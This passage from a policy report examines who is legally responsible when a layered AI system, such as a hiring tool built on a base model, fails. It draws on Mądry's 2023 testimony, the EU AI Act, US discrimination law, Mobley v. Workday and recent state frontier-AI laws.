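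Hopkins and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each model. This left most of the upstream work in place and probably makes the effect look stronger than it would be for a developer who could retrain everything. But many businesses that rent a closed model cannot change any of its layers. Mądry's prediction about inheritance is partly borne out, but in these experiments downstream developers inherited a restriction on their choices more than a ready-made defect.

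### Financial firms and common models

Financial authorities now share Mądry's concern about firms relying on the same models, but they still describe it mostly as a future risk. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks and misprice credit at the same time. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the top three outside model suppliers accounted for 44% of the suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

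In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The board identified dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability, and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring it and lacked good data.

Neither body traced a market disruption to a shared language model, so this prediction is untested. To test it, supervisors will need to compare how different banks' models decide on the same borrowers, as well as count suppliers, because two banks with different suppliers could still misprice the same loans.

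## Who should answer when a layered AI system fails?

Mądry asked who would be to blame if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, found a company's AI hiring policy discriminatory. He named four parties who might be: the employer, the company that sold the tool, the curator of its data and the developer of the base model. He also asked who should be responsible "for fixing the problem", which is a separate question because whoever compensates a rejected applicant may have no power to change the model.

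Under US law, an employer can be liable for using a selection method that, for example, rejects far more women than men, unless it can show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under this rule, known as *disparate impact*, nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate or was careless, and the employer generally cannot escape liability by pointing out that somebody else built the tool. So the employer in Mądry's example may have to answer for a fault that it can neither see nor repair. The high-school graduates in his other example might have no claim, because the law does not forbid bias against a school unless it amounts to bias against a protected group, such as a race.

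### When everyone was careful

Mądry also worried that a system might fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care". Such a failure matters most in negligence law, where an injured person usually has to show that somebody did not take reasonable care.

In the earlier example, an update made the summariser leave out voluntary work. Many women returning from a career break had no other recent experience, so the tool now ranks them lower. The base-model developer had run the standard bias tests, and the data curator had removed names and sexes from the training records. The vendor had checked the summariser and the scoring model separately, and the employer had followed the vendor's instructions. Each company did roughly what a careful company would do, so a negligence claim could fail against all four.

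Courts could partly close this gap by deciding that a careful vendor tests the combined product, as well as each part, after every update. But the vendor can only do that if it knows about the update, and it may not.

### What Mądry and Hickok asked for

At the hearing, Connolly doubted that Congress would do better with AI than it had with social media, whose founders had become billionaires without much interference. Mądry replied that regulation was "a very important tool", but he warned against rushing it and said that even rushed regulation might be too slow for AI. He wanted government to begin by asking companies what their algorithms' objectives were, how anyone would know whether those objectives had been met, and how the public could have input. He said government "cannot abdicate AI to the big tech". Connolly said he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal regulation, and Mądry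 answered that this was what worried him.

Asking companies about their aims might have exposed a chatbot designed to maximise the time people spend on it. Such questions would help the rejected applicant less, because a developer with good aims can still release a faulty base model.

Mądry came closest to a supply-chain rule when he asked whether every company in the chain should have to "meet a set of specifications or communicate their design process". He left that as a question, and he proposed no liability rule in his written statement or at the hearing. (Mace and Connolly also sent him written questions, and he published a selection from that exchange in May 2023 on Thoughts on AI Policy, the blog he shared with his co-authors.)

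Mądry was more specific before a Senate subcommittee on June 13, 2023, but his topic was how AI could deceive and manipulate people. By then he was on leave from MIT and working at OpenAI, and he said he was testifying in a personal capacity. He suggested requiring labels on AI-generated content aimed at consumers. He also suggested rules modeled on the laws against money laundering, which would require companies providing sufficiently capable AI services to identify their clients, watch for suspicious activity and report it to agencies such as the FBI. This duty on upstream companies concerns wrongdoing by their customers and would not make a developer answer for a defect in its own model.

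Mądry's collaborators wrote more about liability than he did. In their June 2023 essay, Cen and colleagues warned that a dominant supplier could use non-negotiable terms of service to shift liability to its customers. They wanted regulators to monitor this along with prices. On August 7, four of them (Cen, Hopkins, Struckman and Videgaray) published "Three proposals for regulating AI". Mądry signed neither essay, so the proposals can't be attributed to him.

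Hickok asked Congress for much more, calling in her written testimony for legislation to make algorithms more transparent, limit their bias and hold technology companies accountable. She described Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for a new agency as "a good starting point". She also wanted the White House budget office to issue its overdue rules on how federal agencies use AI. The office issued them in March 2024, but they bind agencies as users of AI and don't directly regulate developers.

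On March 30, 2023, three weeks after the hearing, Hickok's organisation filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The organisation described GPT-4 as biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and asked the FTC to stop further commercial releases of GPT models until OpenAI met certain safeguards. The complaint targeted the base-model developer directly, which Mądry had not asked anyone to do. But it was a request to control a product, and it did not settle how a developer, a vendor and an employer should share the blame for a bad decision.

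### Which layer the law now reaches

Lawmakers and judges have since put duties on every layer, but for different kinds of harm.

| Law or commitment | Who has the duty | What a wrongly rejected applicant gains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Base-model developer | No compensation, but the vendor gets information |
| EU AI Act, rules on hiring tools | Vendor and employer | A better-tested tool and human oversight |
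| US discrimination law | Employer, and possibly the vendor | A chance to sue |
| California and New York frontier laws | Largest base-model developers | Almost nothing |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Nothing enforceable |

The EU AI Act comes nearest to the duty to "communicate" that Mądry floated. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document its capabilities and limits well enough for firms that build on it to meet their own legal duties, and to give those firms the documentation. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, and downstream firms can complain to it about a supplier that breaks the rules. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is among the most capable.

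Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could qualify. It is less clear what else would. The Commission reads the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that neither the Commission's guidelines nor the accompanying code of practice is binding.

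The Act also treats AI used in recruitment as high-risk and gives the tool's provider and the employer separate duties. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

None of this determines who must pay compensation when a system causes harm. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It covers software and the makers of faulty components, so in principle it could apply to a base-model developer. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination alone.

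*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest real case to Mądry's example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, was turned down for more than 100 jobs after applying through Workday's hiring platform. He sued Workday but none of the employers. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let much of the case continue. She held that a vendor can count as an employer's agent under discrimination law if the employer hands over the work of screening out candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

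Lin's reasoning moves responsibility one layer up, from the employer to the vendor. It would be harder to apply to a base model developer that only supplies a general ability to process text, because that developer has not taken over anyone's hiring. California's employment regulations have taken a similar approach since October 2025 and can treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as that employer's agent.

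Private lawsuits like Mobley's matter more than they did when Mądry testified. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement, so the EEOC is now less likely to make the finding Mądry imagined.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed, because Garcia alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI's product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claim went to trial. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a book chapter on US law, describes significant obstacles to holding either developers or deployers clearly responsible for a foundation model's output.

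### Laws for catastrophes

State lawmakers in the US introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. Only a few put duties on base-model developers.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is the best known of its kind. Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. By August 2026 three states had such laws, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026).

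The upstream accountability these laws create is for disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hiring tool could treat a million people unfairly without coming close to either threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would use much the same definition for its strongest powers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

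A different California law, in force since January 2026, applies to smaller harms. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. No layer can use that defense, but the court must still decide how to divide the blame.

The state laws may not last. Scientific American reported that an executive order directs the Justice Department to sue states over certain AI laws. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration also acted directly on base models in June 2026, when it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Such actions give the government a great deal of influence over upstream companies before a release, but don't give an injured person a legal claim afterwards.

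The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. On December 3 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors might find a flaw in a base model before it spreads, but only if they look for that kind of flaw.

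### Should the rules apply to models or to uses?

Many people think lawmakers should leave base models alone and regulate what people do with them. The same model can draft an advertisement and screen a job applicant, and only the second use puts anyone's livelihood at stake. An auditor can check whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but a base model has no single task to check. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make the related point that policymakers designed many of their policy tools for AI with one job, on assumptions that may not suit general-purpose AI.

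The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues for punishing harmful conduct after it occurs, which is how most US law works. The firm's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* calls rules on development an indirect "bank shot" at the real target. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the answer. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules on domestic uses broadly feasible and rules on frontier development much less so, partly because countries are competing to develop AI.

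Regulating uses of AI can be more burdensome than regulating models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues. Supporters of rules on models point out that such rules concentrate the paperwork on a few developers. A ten-person firm that buys a hiring tool is poorly placed to investigate the model inside it.

Rules that apply only downstream can also weaken safety upstream. According to an article in Fast Company Middle East, a developer that knows its customers must meet a safety standard may test less and leave the rest to them. Customers may not be able to make up for this. In the fairness experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, developers who could retrain only the last layer of a model lost accuracy because of a choice made upstream.

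In a 2025 stakeholder analysis, Aspen Hopkins, Isabella Struckman and others separated four responses to harm after an AI failure: recourse, repair, reparation and prevention. They worked through a health-care supply chain in three markets, two with different kinds of integration between companies and one free market, and asked how each party's position would affect the response it could get. They argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and backups that help people isolate and correct faults in other industries. The markets are simplified, so the analysis explains why a hospital might struggle to get a faulty model repaired, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

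The practical remedy is for information to pass both ways between AI suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that these organisations need to know how the AI was developed and need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. The EU's documentation rule mostly deals with the first need. A complaint to the Commission may eventually force a supplier to act, but an employer with a faulty hiring tool needs someone who will respond promptly.

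Some proposals would give developers legal protection in return for safety work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes letting developers choose to be certified by private bodies that the government oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This is reasonable when a criminal uses a model for fraud, but it fits Mądry's case badly, because a vendor that builds a hiring tool on a base model is using it as the developer intended.

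Asking who could have prevented a particular fault at the lowest cost is more helpful than choosing between models and uses. Lawyers call that party the least-cost avoider. Curl and Rozenshtein use the idea to decide where rules should apply, though they note that upstream rules tend to be blunter.

Responsibility for an outage often belongs with the customer, who can arrange a second supplier. The developer is responsible for an update that changes a model's behaviour, because it can warn customers in advance. When two models work properly on their own but discriminate when combined, the vendor that joined them is best placed to test the combination, provided its suppliers give it enough access. Responsibility for a bias shared by hundreds of employers is harder to assign, because neither a single employer nor the base-model developer is likely to notice it. A vendor with many customers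 could find the pattern, as could a regulator with the power to collect hiring records from all the employers.
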